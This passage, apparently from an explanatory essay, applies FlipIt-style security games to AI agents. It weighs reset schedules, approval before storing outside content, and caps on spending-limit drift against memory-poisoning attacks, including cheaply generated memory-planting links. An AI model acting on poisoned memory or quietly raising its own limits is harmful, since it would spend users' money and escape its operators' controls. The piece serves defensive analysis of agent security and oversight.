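For AI agents, k may be tiny, since free tools generate the memory-planting links that Microsoft found. If an attack costs almost nothing, no affordable reset schedule will make attackers give up. Raising their cost, for example by requiring approval before the agent stores anything from an outside source, may then work better than resetting more often.

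The defender's move also has to remove the attacker. In one variant of the game, the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall its software, which takes more resources. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who used a previously unknown flaw. Similarly, deleting a false entry doesn't remove the false information if copies remain.

Later versions of the game cover several resources, starting with *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014). In one version, the attacker needs every resource, and in another a single one is enough. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) lists further versions with a threshold number of resources or a limit on how often players may move. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), both sides have a budget. A game with both a threshold and a limited pace comes close to the example of 31 servers, where the intruder needs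 11 but can take only one every two days.

### Counting partial faults

In FlipIt, nobody can control part of a resource, as *BG-FlipIn* (2025) states in its summary of the rules. The game therefore can't represent an agent that is 5 per cent off. A graded model could measure how far each agent i has moved from its reviewed baseline and call this dᵢ. If an attacker can add at most r of drift per week across the whole group, and every agent returns to its baseline every T weeks, then at any time

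$$\sum_i d_i \le rT$$

because the resets have removed all older changes.

Suppose each agent starts with a spending limit of £100, the attacker can raise the limits by £50 a week in total, and resets happen every four weeks. Between resets, the limits can rise by at most £200 in total. That could raise one agent's limit to £300, or forty agents' limits to £105 each. The mobile adversary model would count one faulty agent in the first case and forty in the second, although the extra spending allowed is the same. Adding up drift across agents works better for money than for secrets, since one agent that leaks a password does more damage than forty that each come slightly closer to leaking one.

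Sousa could only estimate r, the rate at which an intruder would take over servers, but an agent's operator can enforce part of it. For example, software outside the agent can block spending limits from rising by more than a set amount each week without a person's approval. The cap has to apply to what the agent may do, because the amount of changed text is a poor measure of harm. Chen and colleagues list attacks that change no more than four bytes of a file, and changing a single byte can turn a £100 limit into £900.
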